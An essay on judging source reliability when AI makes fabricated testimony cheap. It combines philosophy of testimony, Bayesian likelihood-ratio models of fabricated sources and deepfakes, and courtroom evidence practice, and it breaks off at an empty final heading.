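# Judging which sources are reliable when fabricated testimony is cheap

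## Testimony, source reliability and fabricated sources

In philosophy, testimony is anything one party asserts that another may come to believe because of the assertion. A friend who reports last night's score gives testimony, and so does the author of a textbook or a hotel review. People get most of their beliefs about history, science and distant places from testimony, and they check almost none of them. AI search tools, which retrieve web pages, select among them and write an answer with citations, also depend on testimony.

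Anyone who learns from testimony needs a way to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. For most of history, inventing a convincing witness took work, because someone had to forge letters or keep up an assumed identity. Language models, which write fluent text on request, have removed most of that work, so one operator can now publish under hundreds of invented names for very little money.

### When a hearer may believe

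Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a chapter he published in 1748, held that people learn to trust witnesses only from experience. They have found that reports usually match the facts, that memory is fairly good, that most people lean towards the truth and that liars feel shame when caught. Since this trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume thought hearers should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in the matter, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

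Philosophers who follow Hume in reducing trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference are called reductionists, a term C. A. J. Coady introduced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives their condition in two parts. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and must have no unanswered evidence against it. Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known recent defender of such a view, argues that dropping the need for positive reasons would make hearers gullible, since they could then rightly believe a random blogger on an arbitrary website just because they had no reason to doubt.

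If we need reasons to trust testimony, it is hard to see where they would come from. To learn that people generally tell the truth, I might check Alice's word against Bill's, but then I need to check Bill, and I soon come back to Alice or go on forever. Fricker avoids this problem by requiring only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Critics reply that even this is too strict, since a three-year-old has no such reasons and still learns from her parents, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Fricker accepts the point about children and exempts them.

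Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought nature had given people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. His main evidence was that trust is strongest in very young children and that experience weakens it. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do. Coady defended a position of this kind in the twentieth century. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, he held that testimony is an irreplaceable source of knowledge, much like perception and memory. On this view, hearers have a presumptive right to believe what they are told unless a reason for doubt turns up.

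Easy fabrication does the most damage to default trust, which relies on deceit being uncommon, a premise Reid states openly. He thinks even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie, because lying goes against human inclination and nobody does it without some inducement. Deceit therefore weakens the authority of testimony without destroying it. But his argument concerns human speakers, whereas a text generator has no inclination to truth for a lie to overcome, and its operator needs to give in to temptation only once to publish ten thousand false reports. The proportion of lies among messages can rise steeply even if the proportion of liars stays the same. Default trust also requires only that the hearer have no reason for doubt, and an operator can easily build a false source that gives none. A good deal of what a search returns now resembles Fricker's blogger, originally a philosopher's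 test case.

Defenders of default trust can answer that someone who learns a channel is full of invented sources has gained a reason to doubt every unknown source in it, so the presumptive right to trust lapses there. This seems correct, but it is a large concession to Fricker, because Reid's follower must then look for positive reasons to trust sources in that channel. Reductionists also face problems. Hume relies on our experience of truthful witnesses, but those witnesses were human beings, most of them with something to lose, and the experience does not carry over to a different population of speakers. Fricker requires reasons that do not rest on testimony, but nearly everything a reader can find out about an unknown web author (the biography, the followers, the admiring reviews) is more testimony, and the same operator may have produced all of it.

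### Reliability in numbers

We can describe a source's reliability with two numbers, since "reliable" in these debates means something like "usually right", which is too loose for what follows. The hit rate, $t$, is the chance that the source asserts a claim when the claim is true. The false-alarm rate, $e$, is the chance that it asserts the claim when the claim is false. Both can differ by subject. For example, a friend who never errs about her own taste in music may be very unreliable on politics.

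Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, gives the worth of a report. Write $C$ for the claim and $R$ for the report. Then

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{t \cdot P(C)}{P(R)}, \qquad P(\text{not } C \mid R) = \frac{e \cdot P(\text{not } C)}{P(R)}.$$

Dividing the one by the other removes $P(R)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{t}{e} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

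The odds after the report are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, $t/e$. If a claim starts at even odds and a source with $t = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$ asserts it, the ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the claim had started at one chance in a thousand, the same report would raise it only to a little under 1%. This is close to Hume's advice to ask whether it is more likely that a witness to a miracle is lying or mistaken than that the miracle happened.

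The strength of a report as evidence depends only on the ratio of the source's hit rate (the share of truths it asserts) to its false-alarm rate (the share of falsehoods it asserts). A source that asserts 90% of the truths in its field and 10% of the falsehoods has a ratio of 9, and so does a cautious source that asserts 9% of the truths and 1% of the falsehoods. A source that asserts a claim equally often whether or not it is true has a ratio of 1, so its report is worthless as evidence however sincere it sounds. Reducing false alarms can raise the ratio far more than increasing hits. A perfect hit rate would raise the first source's ratio from 9 to 10, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 90.

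When there are several sources, it also matters whether they are independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, what one says tells you nothing about what another says. Two good thermometers agree nearly all the time because both respond to the temperature, so their agreement is no evidence that they depend on each other. Agreement is suspicious when the truth cannot explain it, as when two reporters print the same misspelt name. The likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply, so two sources with a ratio of 9 each turn even odds into 81 to 1. If one source merely copies the other, their combined ratio is still only 9. Reid likewise thought testimony could become irresistible when many disinterested witnesses agreed without any chance to confer.

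### Synthetic testimony

Synthetic testimony is machine-made content presented as the honest report of a person or institution that never made it. A fabricated source is an account, author, site or organisation invented to give such testimony. If someone invents a retired nurse called Margaret and has a chatbot write her recommendation of a supplement, the recommendation is synthetic testimony and Margaret is a fabricated source. If a clinic manager has a chatbot draft a page of opening hours, reads it through and publishes it in the clinic's name, the page is not synthetic testimony, because the clinic is responsible for it.

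Machine-written text is thus not necessarily fabricated or false, and human testimony can be either. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared the amount of AI text in monthly samples of new websites, from August 2022 to May 2025, with the rate of factually incorrect statements. It found no significant link (a correlation of −0.19, with p = 0.27), although most of the American adults surveyed believed that there was one. Thirty-three monthly samples could easily miss a modest effect, and the study covers the web at large, where Dolezal and colleagues think most machine text is produced for money and little of it for coordinated deception. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a text is false because a machine wrote it.

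Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot's own output is testimony, though most who study testimony have thought it is not. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions: that a chatbot doesn't intend to inform anyone, that nobody can hold it responsible for its output, and that it isn't a proper object of trust, because a machine can disappoint its user but not betray her. Fricker called recorded railway station announcements "fake testimony", but granted that a traveller who learns that a machine is speaking still has grounds to believe it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar, because a liar has beliefs to misreport. Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for output that states something true or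 false, reaches the hearer without direct human involvement, and seems to her much like a person's speech.

Whether we call a source's output testimony makes little difference to calculating its reliability, since a thermometer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate just as a person does. The worry about responsibility is more serious. Hume relied on shame to keep witnesses honest, and for extraordinary claims he wanted witnesses who had a great deal to lose if caught in a falsehood. A railway company is responsible for its recorded announcements, but a statement nobody is responsible for lacks that pressure against false alarms.

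### How much web text is machine-made

The most careful recent estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, going back to January 2019, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran two AI detectors on these pages. One is a classifier that its developer trained on labelled examples. The other, which scored only the pages with English on them, measures how predictable the text is to a pair of language models.

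The study's main contribution is its correction for detector errors. Almost no page from before 2022 can be machine-written, so Visokay and colleagues counted any flag on those pages as a false alarm and calculated the false-alarm rate for each kind of page. They also tested whether their two detectors were independent. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the two flagged 5,278 of the same pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if they were independent. They left a third detector, a commercial product from the developer of the classifier, out of the estimate. On labelled texts, it had missed 36% of those the classifier missed but only 4% of those the classifier caught, so including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

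The share of machine text was 33% on English-only pages, compared with 17% on pages with no English, and 30% on .com addresses, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu. It was also lower on sites with more and stronger links from the rest of the web, falling from 27.5% on the least connected sites to 12% on the few hundred best connected.

The estimate leaves out pages behind a login, which include most social media. It also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which excludes the single review or comment, where an invented witness is especially useful. Nobody can directly measure how much machine text the detectors miss on real pages, so that figure comes from labelled collections, and it is poor for languages other than English. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also from 2026, Pew Research Center ran a version of the same classifier over English pages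 from July 2026 and flagged only 10%. Pew did not correct for missed text, but the classifier catches roughly seven in ten machine-written English texts, so a correction would bring its figure to perhaps 14%. The remaining gap between this and the 24% estimate probably comes from differences in cut-off scores and in the text each team gave the detector. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the statistical interval around the 24% (22.9 to 24.4).

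The shares are higher among new pages. Dolezal and colleagues classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The marketing firm Graphite, whose count appears in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), puts the share at around half of new English-language articles since early 2025. These figures all measure machine authorship rather than fabricated sources, so they are at most a ceiling on the share of sources that are fabricated.

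### What a hearer has to go on

A hearer seldom knows a stranger's hit rate or false-alarm rate and has to guess at them from outward signs. Hume's grounds for suspicion include several of these signs, and most practical methods of judging sources use five. The hearer can ask whether the report is plausible and consistent, whether other sources agree with it, whether the source has a track record of true claims, and who vouches for the source. She can also look for signs of effort, such as careful prose or a well-made site, which used to show that somebody had thought the claim worth the trouble.

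## How fabricated reports weaken the evidence in a single message

Before a hearer looks for any of these signs, a report is weaker evidence if some of the sources around it are invented. For example, a stranger on an online forum about joint pain writes that a certain supplement works. Some posters are real people who have tried it, while others are invented, like Margaret the nurse, and the seller runs their accounts.

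### The mixture formula

Write $f$ for the fabricated share, the probability that a source the hearer meets in this forum is fabricated, and $s$ for the chance that a fabricated source asserts the claim. A real poster has a hit rate $t$ and a false-alarm rate $e$. The seller's posters assert it with the same chance $s$ either way, since nobody behind them cares whether the supplement works. The report $R$ can come from a real poster or from a fabricated one, and the chances add:

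$$P(R \mid C) = (1-f)\,t + f s, \qquad P(R \mid \text{not } C) = (1-f)\,e + f s.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a report from an unknown source in the forum:

$$\frac{(1-f)\,t + f s}{(1-f)\,e + f s}.$$

The term $fs$ appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction, and adding the same positive amount to both pulls a fraction larger than 1 towards 1. Suppose real posters have $t = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, and the seller's posters always praise the product, so $s = 1$. With no fabricated posters, the ratio is 9, and a hearer who started at even odds would end up at 90%. If half the posters are fabricated, the ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the hearer would end up at 63%. If nine in ten are fabricated, it is 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1, and the hearer would end up at 52%.

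The first few fabricated posters weaken the evidence most. The ratio falls from 9 to 4.8 when one poster in ten is fabricated, and more reliable real posters would not help much. If $s = 1$, the ratio can never exceed $1/f$, even when the real posters are infallible. Lowering the real posters' false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would give a ratio of 90 with no fabricated posters, but about 8 with one in ten.

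Fabricated sources weaken the evidence from cautious posters more than the evidence from talkative ones. If real posters assert only 9% of truths and 1% of falsehoods, and one poster in ten is fabricated, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.7. When the real posters are talkative, it falls that far only if half of all posters are fabricated. Most people say nothing about most things, so the cautious case is probably closer to ordinary life online.

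The fabricated share is also measured across all posters, and it can be higher among those who praise the supplement. If half of all posters are fabricated and the claim starts at even odds, fabricated posters always praise the supplement and real ones do so half the time, so two thirds of the posts praising it come from fabricated posters.

### Reports against the fabricators' claim

Now suppose a poster writes that the supplement did nothing. We can treat this as a report of the opposite claim and assume that real posters are as good at reporting failure as success, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The seller's posters never complain, so for this claim $s = 0$ and the ratio is

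$$\frac{(1-f) \times 0.9}{(1-f) \times 0.1} = 9.$$

The $(1-f)$ cancels, so the complaint is equally strong evidence however many posters the seller invents. Where nine posters in ten are fabricated, complaints are rarer because only one poster in ten could write one, but it would take about 26 independent messages of praise to balance a single complaint.

She can do this only if she knows which side the fabricators are on and they stay on it. A rival company might invent unhappy customers, but some operators favour neither side and want only to cause confusion. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, describes a propaganda method, usually associated with Russia, of spreading contradictory stories until readers hesitate to believe anything. If fabricated sources split evenly between the two sides, $s$ is 0.5 for each, and with half the sources fabricated, a report for either side has a ratio of 2.3.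 A hearer who knows that some sources are fabricated but has no idea which side they favour must also use 2.3 for a single message, even if they all favour the same side.

| Fabricated share | Report for the fabricators' claim | The same, when real sources seldom speak | Report against their claim | Report on either side, when fabricators split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
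| 1% | 8.3 | 5.0 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 1.2 |

### Fallis on the information a video carries

The philosopher Don Fallis reached much the same result for video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), which asks why deepfakes are such a serious threat to knowledge. Deepfakes are realistic videos made with machine learning that tend to show people doing or saying things they never did. Fallis's answer uses a technical notion of information, which *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), a law review article on faked evidence in court, quotes at length. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The greater the difference, the more information the signal carries.

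If we count a video of a politician taking a bribe as a report that the politician took one, its likelihood ratio is $t/e$, where $t$ is the chance that such a video turns up if the bribe happened and $e$ is the chance that it turns up if the bribe did not happen. Fallis holds that deepfakes raise the probability of a false positive, so even genuine videos carry less information than they used to. In the worked example, a fabricated share of one half raises the top of the fraction only from 0.9 to 0.95, but the bottom from 0.1 to 0.55.

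Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. Some king snakes, which are not venomous, have nearly the same colouring as the venomous coral snake, so where both live, the colouring is a poorer sign of venom. An expert who can tell the two apart is unaffected. The fabricated share likewise depends on the hearer, because it matters to her only among the sources she cannot already recognise as fake.

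Fallis's account is mostly about how much information videos carry in general. The formula adds that fakes need not weaken all videos equally. If the only people making fakes of a politician are enemies who want to show bribe-taking, a clip of the politician turning down a bribe is as good evidence as it ever was.

### Fake barns

If someone sees a genuine video and believes it, her belief is true, but it may not be knowledge. Philosophers often discuss this problem using an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. A driver passes through countryside where, unknown to her, most of the apparent barns are painted fronts put up for tourists. She happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. She is right, and her eyes are working well, but many people think she doesn't know it is a barn, because she could easily have been looking at a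 front.

Matthews and Kidd describe a medical version in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*. In 2019, researchers at a hospital in Israel made fake CT scans by adding tumours to real ones, and tested whether three radiologists could spot them. Matthews and Kidd imagine a radiologist who examines one untouched scan and correctly finds no tumour, unaware that an attacker has added tumours to all the other scans in the batch. They think she doesn't know that the scan is healthy, because she could easily have picked another one and been wrong.

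I find this example less convincing than the barn example, because the clean scan contradicts the fabricator's claim. An attacker who only adds tumours never produces a clean scan, so a clean scan is as good evidence of health as before. The radiologist would have been wrong about a different patient. The example works much better if she finds a real tumour in the one untouched scan, or if the attacker also erases tumours.

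The formula can use the hearer's estimate of the fabricated share, to judge whether her confidence is reasonable, or the actual share, to judge whether her method is reliable. The driver has never heard of barn fronts, so her estimate is zero and her confidence is reasonable given what she knows. But the actual share on that road is high, so her way of identifying barns goes wrong most of the time. Philosophers who tie knowledge to the hearer's evidence will tend to use her estimate, and those who tie it to the reliability of her method will use the actual share.

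Philosophers also disagree about whether rare fakes matter at all. Duncan Pritchard measures the risk of error by how little would have to change for the belief to be false, not by how probable the error is. His measure is meant to explain why a lottery ticket holder with a one-in-millions chance of winning still doesn't seem to know, before the draw, that the ticket will lose. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) argues that Pritchard cannot escape scepticism about videos by saying that sophisticated deepfakes are improbable, because he would have to give up his own measure of risk. On that measure, a few good fakes might prevent viewers from gaining knowledge from videos. On the formula, a fabricated share of 1% only lowers a ratio from 9 to 8.3. I think the formula's answer is the useful one for someone deciding how confident to be.

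### When the likelihood of fakes is enough

Harris asks whether fakes have to exist to do damage. He takes knowledge to be true belief plus warrant, where warrant is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Fakes can cause false beliefs, make people too wary to form true ones, or remove the warrant from a true belief. Harris considers three accounts of when fakes remove warrant, and in each of them only fakes that are convincing and relevant to the belief can do so.

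On the existence view, such fakes weaken a hearer's warrant when they actually exist in the hearer's environment. Harris objects with a story about an election, in which a voter sees a genuine video of a politician using a slur. No fake exists, but the politician's opponents were about to make one and dropped the plan when the real video came out. The voter could very easily have been fooled, but on the existence view this doesn't affect the voter's warrant.

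On the ability view, a message is weaker evidence if somebody could have faked it, even if nobody has made such a fake yet. Harris thinks this leads to too much scepticism, because anyone can lie, yet people still learn from what others tell them. The view also gives no special importance to new tools, since film studios could fake video long ago at great expense. And it treats all content alike, although viewers have much more reason to doubt a video of a politician uttering a slur than one of a politician uttering a platitude, which is just as easy to fake.

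Harris defends the propensity view, on which warrant weakens as convincing and relevant fakes become more likely to exist in an environment. That likelihood depends on people's ability and motive to introduce fakes and to remove them. A society with perfect forgery tools but no motive to deceive would have little to worry about. A customer at a used-car lot should doubt what she hears about the cars but not about the weather, which the sellers have little motive to lie about.

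The propensity view fits the formula well. The fabricated share is a probability, not a count, so it can be high before anyone has found a fake. The motive to fake a particular message goes into $s$, which is high for the slur and close to zero for the platitude. The view also implies that a hearer can estimate the risk of fabrication by asking who would gain from the claim, which was one of Hume's questions about witnesses.

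Harris's election story does show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that fabricators are equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false. The opponents in his story needed a fake video only while they had no real one. If fabricators assert a claim more often when it is false, their reports become evidence against it. Suppose nine in ten sources are fabricated, and these assert the claim with chance 0.5 when it is true and always when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.54/0.91, or about 0.6, so a hearer who receives the report should believe the claim a little less than before.

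Harris, however, mentions a possible future in which automated systems produce most online content regardless of subject. Hearers would then learn very little from considering whether anyone had a motive to fake a message, and fakes of people uttering platitudes might be as common as those of people uttering slurs.

### Recordings as a backstop for testimony

Regina Rini thinks fakes will also make honest sources less honest, whereas the argument so far has assumed that their honesty doesn't change. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings support ordinary testimony in two ways. They correct it, as when the Zapruder film, an amateur's footage of the Kennedy assassination, gave investigators an independent check on witnesses who disagreed about the shots. They also keep speakers careful, which Rini thinks matters more. People know they could be recorded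 at any time, so they have a reason to be truthful even when nobody is recording them. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop.

If viewers stop trusting recordings, speakers have less reason to fear being recorded in a lie, and a public figure may even dismiss a genuine video as a fake. The false-alarm rate of real people then goes up. If it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while the hit rate stays at 0.9, the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate falls from 9 to 4.5. This also weakens reports against the fabricators' claim, which the share of fabricated reports alone does not affect. I don't know of any measurement of how much the fear of being recorded keeps people truthful, so the size of this effect is a guess.

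### The reply from social practice

Several writers think these worries exaggerate how useful recordings ever were as evidence. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, rejects Rini's assumption that watching a video used to be like seeing the event oneself. He follows Sandy Goldberg, who holds that a person reading a thermometer unthinkingly relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Similarly, someone who trusts a news photograph relies on a profession's rules for taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on its willingness to punish people who break them.

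Habgood-Coote supports this with the history of photography. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which dead relatives seemed to hover near the sitter, and in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any more. In 1871 Eugène Appert staged atrocities of the Paris Commune with actors, pasted the heads of real Communards onto them and sold the results widely as prints and postcards. An editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "Everybody 'fakes'". Press photographers later earned trust by publicly committing to accuracy and making "faker" an insult, although cheating with a camera was no harder than before. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, but that this is a change of degree in a practice where some people always broke the rules.

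I think he is right that this is a change of degree, but so is a fall from 9 to 1.1, which leaves almost no evidence. His reply depends on professions being able to identify and punish rule-breakers, but a fabricated source has no career to lose, and its operator can replace it in a minute. He was also reassured by how bad the deepfakes of 2022 were, including one of Volodymyr Zelensky with his head off-centre on his neck. Four years later, Diamantis and colleagues report that laypeople cannot tell deepfakes from genuine recordings and that experts have trouble too.

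Harris makes a related reply to the pessimists in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, a 2024 essay for the magazine *Psyche*. He starts from Barry Stroud's story of a man locked in a room full of television screens who cannot tell whether they show real events. Descartes escaped a similar doubt by arguing that a perfect God would not deceive him, and Harris proposes that trusted sources can serve the same purpose for video. Footage from a reputable news organisation is strong evidence, while the same footage from an anonymous account is weak, however lifelike it looks. He admits that this works only if people trust the right sources, and that some people, such as those who think the Moon landing was staged, do not trust good ones.

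### What courts do with evidence that anyone can fake

Diamantis and colleagues imagine a worst case, "deepest fakes" that cost nothing to make and that nobody can tell from real recordings by examining the content. They think courts will cope, because courts have always had to deal with witnesses who can easily lie. Medieval courts left some of these cases to God. A judge or priest might make an accused man carry a hot iron for nine paces, and three days later the court checked whether his hands were healing. The Church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215. For centuries afterwards, English courts refused to hear many of the people they expected to lie, including the parties to a civil case and anyone with a stake in the outcome. Legislators began to repeal those rules in the 1840s.

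Modern courts let nearly anyone testify and test what they say through cross-examination and other evidence. They do not rely on jurors to spot liars, which would be unreliable because people distinguish lies from truth only about 54% of the time. Judges treated photographs similarly. In 1881 New York's highest court compared a photograph to a painted portrait, which a jury could consider if other testimony showed it to be a good likeness.

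Diamantis and colleagues illustrate this for deepest fakes with a trial over a car crash. A woman filming her dog doing a trick accidentally caught the crash in the background. She has no connection to either driver, swears that the video is unaltered and hands over her phone with the file still on it. Anyone could have generated such a video, but she has no apparent reason to. Diamantis and colleagues therefore oppose excluding all video that could be fake. If courts do exclude some, they suggest excluding only video from witnesses with a plausible motive to lie. Courts in Illinois and Virginia have already refused to doubt recordings merely because fakes are possible.

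Some evidence suggests that jurors already think this way. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that juries in the TRUE research project were uneasy about relying on videos whose makers were not there to testify, though they were not much concerned about deepfakes.

### How much knowing the channel restores

These replies all depend on the fabricated share differing from one channel to another, and the formula shows how much this can help. Suppose half of a hearer's messages come through a channwhere 1% of sources are fabricated and half through one where 99% are. If she cannot tell the channels apart, the overall share is one half and each message has a ratio of 1.7. If she can, messages from the first channel have a ratio of 8.3 and those from the second are nearly worthless. She recovers most of the evidence just by knowing which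 channel each message came through, even though the sources are no more honest.

This works only if she knows which channel the clip came from. A clip on TikTok can show a fake CNN presenter introducing a fake video. If three in ten of the clips that seem to come from a broadcaster are imitations, a clip with its logo has a ratio of about 2.5, even if the broadcaster has never published a fake. Harris advises going to the broadcaster directly, and signed recordings may eventually help as well. But as Diamantis and colleagues point out, this does not help the broadcaster, which still has to decide whether to believe footage from strangers.

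Diamantis and colleagues also expect the public to adapt, as it did when people learned not to believe everything they read online. This would protect people from being deceived, but it would not restore the lost evidence. The ratio of 1.1 already applies to a hearer who knows the fabricated share exactly and discounts for it perfectly. She will seldom be fooled but will learn almost nothing from the praise. Courts do better because they can check something outside the message, such as a witness in person or the phone that holds the file. Someone reading a forum usually has neither. If nine in ten posters there are fabricated and a real nurse writes that the supplement helped her, her post has a ratio of 1.1 however careful she is, unless the reader can find out something about her that the seller could not have made up.

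## Judging a source by what it says

Someone reading the joint-pain forum usually can't find out who a poster is, but she can judge the poster by what he writes. If a stranger writes that knees get stiff when people stop using them, she will probably trust him a little more. If he instead writes that magnets regrow cartilage, she will trust him less, and perhaps also find the claim very slightly less absurd than before. Philosophers and psychologists have built Bayesian models in which one report changes both the hearer's belief in the claim and her trust in the source.

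### A source that either knows or guesses

The simplest of these models comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Their paper *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) dealt with faulty instruments, and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) gives a model that covers witnesses too. In this model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable source asserts the claim with probability $a$ whether or not it is true. Before the report, the hearer gives probability $r$ to the source being reliable and $c$ to the claim being true.

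As far as the claim goes, this is the mixture formula for fabricated sources again, with real sources that never err ($t = 1$, $e = 0$), a fabricated share of $1-r$ and $s = a$. The likelihood ratio of the report is

$$\frac{r + (1-r)\,a}{(1-r)\,a}.$$

The model adds a rule for trust. A reliable source asserts the claim only if it is true, which by the hearer's lights has chance $c$, while an unreliable source asserts it with chance $a$. So the report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by $c/a$:

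$$\frac{P(\text{reliable} \mid R)}{P(\text{unreliable} \mid R)} = \frac{c}{a} \times \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) sets $a$ to 0.5, as the book does. With that value, a claim raises the hearer's trust in its source if she already thought it more than 50% likely, and lowers her trust if she thought it less than 50% likely. Suppose she gives the magnets a 10% chance and the stranger a 50% chance of being reliable. After reading his post, she should raise the magnets to 25% and lower the stranger to 17%.

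### Earning trust by stating the obvious

A seller can exploit this rule with little effort. Suppose the reader gives an unknown poster, who secretly works for the seller, a 10% chance of being reliable. The poster makes ten sensible claims about ice, stretching and body weight, each of which she already thinks is 90% likely to be true. Each claim multiplies the odds that the poster is reliable by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the claims are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by $1.8^{10}$, about 357, and her trust rises from 10% to 97.5%.

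The eleventh post says that the supplement works, which she thinks is 10% likely. If this had been the first post, it would have raised her belief in the supplement to 12%. After the ten sensible posts, it raises her belief to 90%. The claim also lowers her trust in the poster, since a claim with $c = 0.1$ cuts the odds to a fifth, but her trust is still 89% afterwards, and three more platitudes raise it above its level before the claim.

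An honest source with something new to say does much worse. Suppose a rheumatologist posts ten true statements, three of which surprise the reader as much as the supplement did. The ten statements multiply the odds that the rheumatologist is reliable by $1.8^7 \times 0.2^3$, or about 0.49, which roughly halves them. Checking a surprising claim and finding it true would double the odds, but the reader has only the posts.

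The rule is fairer to a source that answers questions somebody else has picked. If the reader asks a perfectly reliable expert about ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the expert will typically confirm nine and deny one, which multiplies the odds that the expert is reliable by about 40. That is still only a ninth of the increase for the seller's poster, because the seller chose the poster's subjects. People who bring news also choose their subjects, and most news is something their hearers did not expect.

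### A hearer who expects platitudes

The weak point is the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random, which François Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, lists among the limitations of Bovens and Hartmann's model. Merdes and colleagues accept that real sources don't make up their answers this way, but think the assumption is reasonable for a hearer who knows next to nothing about the source. The reader of a forum full of fabricated posters knows more than that, because she knows that unreliable sources there say sensible things until they have something to sell.

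If she expects this, she should raise $a$ for sensible claims. Once she sets it at 0.9 for claims she thinks 90% likely, $c/a$ is 1, and she learns nothing about the poster from any number of such posts. If she thinks fabricated posters always say the sensible thing, so that $a = 1$, ten such posts cut the odds to about a third of what they were. Either way, real people can no longer earn her trust by making sensible claims, even a nurse who gives sound advice on stretching.

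A surprising claim can make its source more or less credible, depending on $a$, the probability that a fabricator would make that claim. For the claim promoting the supplement, $a$ is close to 1. For an odd claim that would profit nobody, it might be 0.02, and if the reader thinks that claim is 10% likely to be true, hearing it multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by five. But this works only until sellers notice, after which they can have their posters make a few odd, harmless claims too.

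*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) presents a newer model that directly includes a source's motive. In the model, a biased source asserts whatever favours its side, and an impartial source tells the truth if it is an expert and guesses if it isn't. Young and de-Wit point out that someone who has watched a politician defend several disastrous party policies will expect praise for the party's next policy even if that one succeeds, whereas a hearer who tracked only reliability would expect another false statement. In their two studies, the model predicted participants' judgements of what a character in a fictional democracy should conclude from claims about government policy.

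The seller's preparation loses most of its value when the reader suspects this kind of bias. If she thinks there is an even chance that a poster is biased towards everything it writes, the ten sensible posts raise the odds that it is an expert by only about a third, because a biased poster would have written them anyway. But she has to suspect the bias beforehand, and the first ten posts don't reveal the seller because advice about ice packs favours nobody.

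### A whole range of reliability

Erik Olsson's model drops the two types. In the version that Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, used for simulations, the hearer considers every possible chance $x$ that the source is right, from 0 to 1. The chance is the same for true and false claims, so $t = x$ and $e = 1 - x$. Her trust is a probability distribution $\tau(x)$ over these values, with mean $m$. A report multiplies the odds of the claim by $m/(1-m)$ and changes the distribution to

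$$\tau_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{x\,c + (1-x)(1-c)}{m\,c + (1-m)(1-c)}\;\tau(x).$$

The numerator is the chance that a source with reliability $x$ would make this claim, either because the claim is true and the source is right, or because the claim is false and the source is wrong. The denominator is the same chance averaged over all values of $x$.

At $x = 0.5$, as in the simpler model, the source's reports are no more informative than a coin flip. Below 0.5, a report is evidence against what it claims, like a report from fabricators who assert a claim mostly when it is false. Psychologists call this anti-reliability.

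Simulations with this model often start from a distribution that favours trust, $\tau(x) = 2x$, which has a mean of two thirds. Ten claims that the hearer thinks 90% likely then raise mean trust to 91%. After that, the seller's pitch raises the hearer's confidence in the supplement from 10% to 54%, compared with 18% if the pitch had come first. The ten earlier claims still help the seller, but less than in the two-type model.

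An honest source that reports surprising news fares worse than before. If it makes a claim that the hearer thinks is 10% likely, her mean trust in it falls from 67% to 55%, and a second such claim on a different subject lowers her trust to 45%. She now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so a third such claim lowers her belief in that claim from 10% to about 8%, even though all three claims may be true.

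### How people do it

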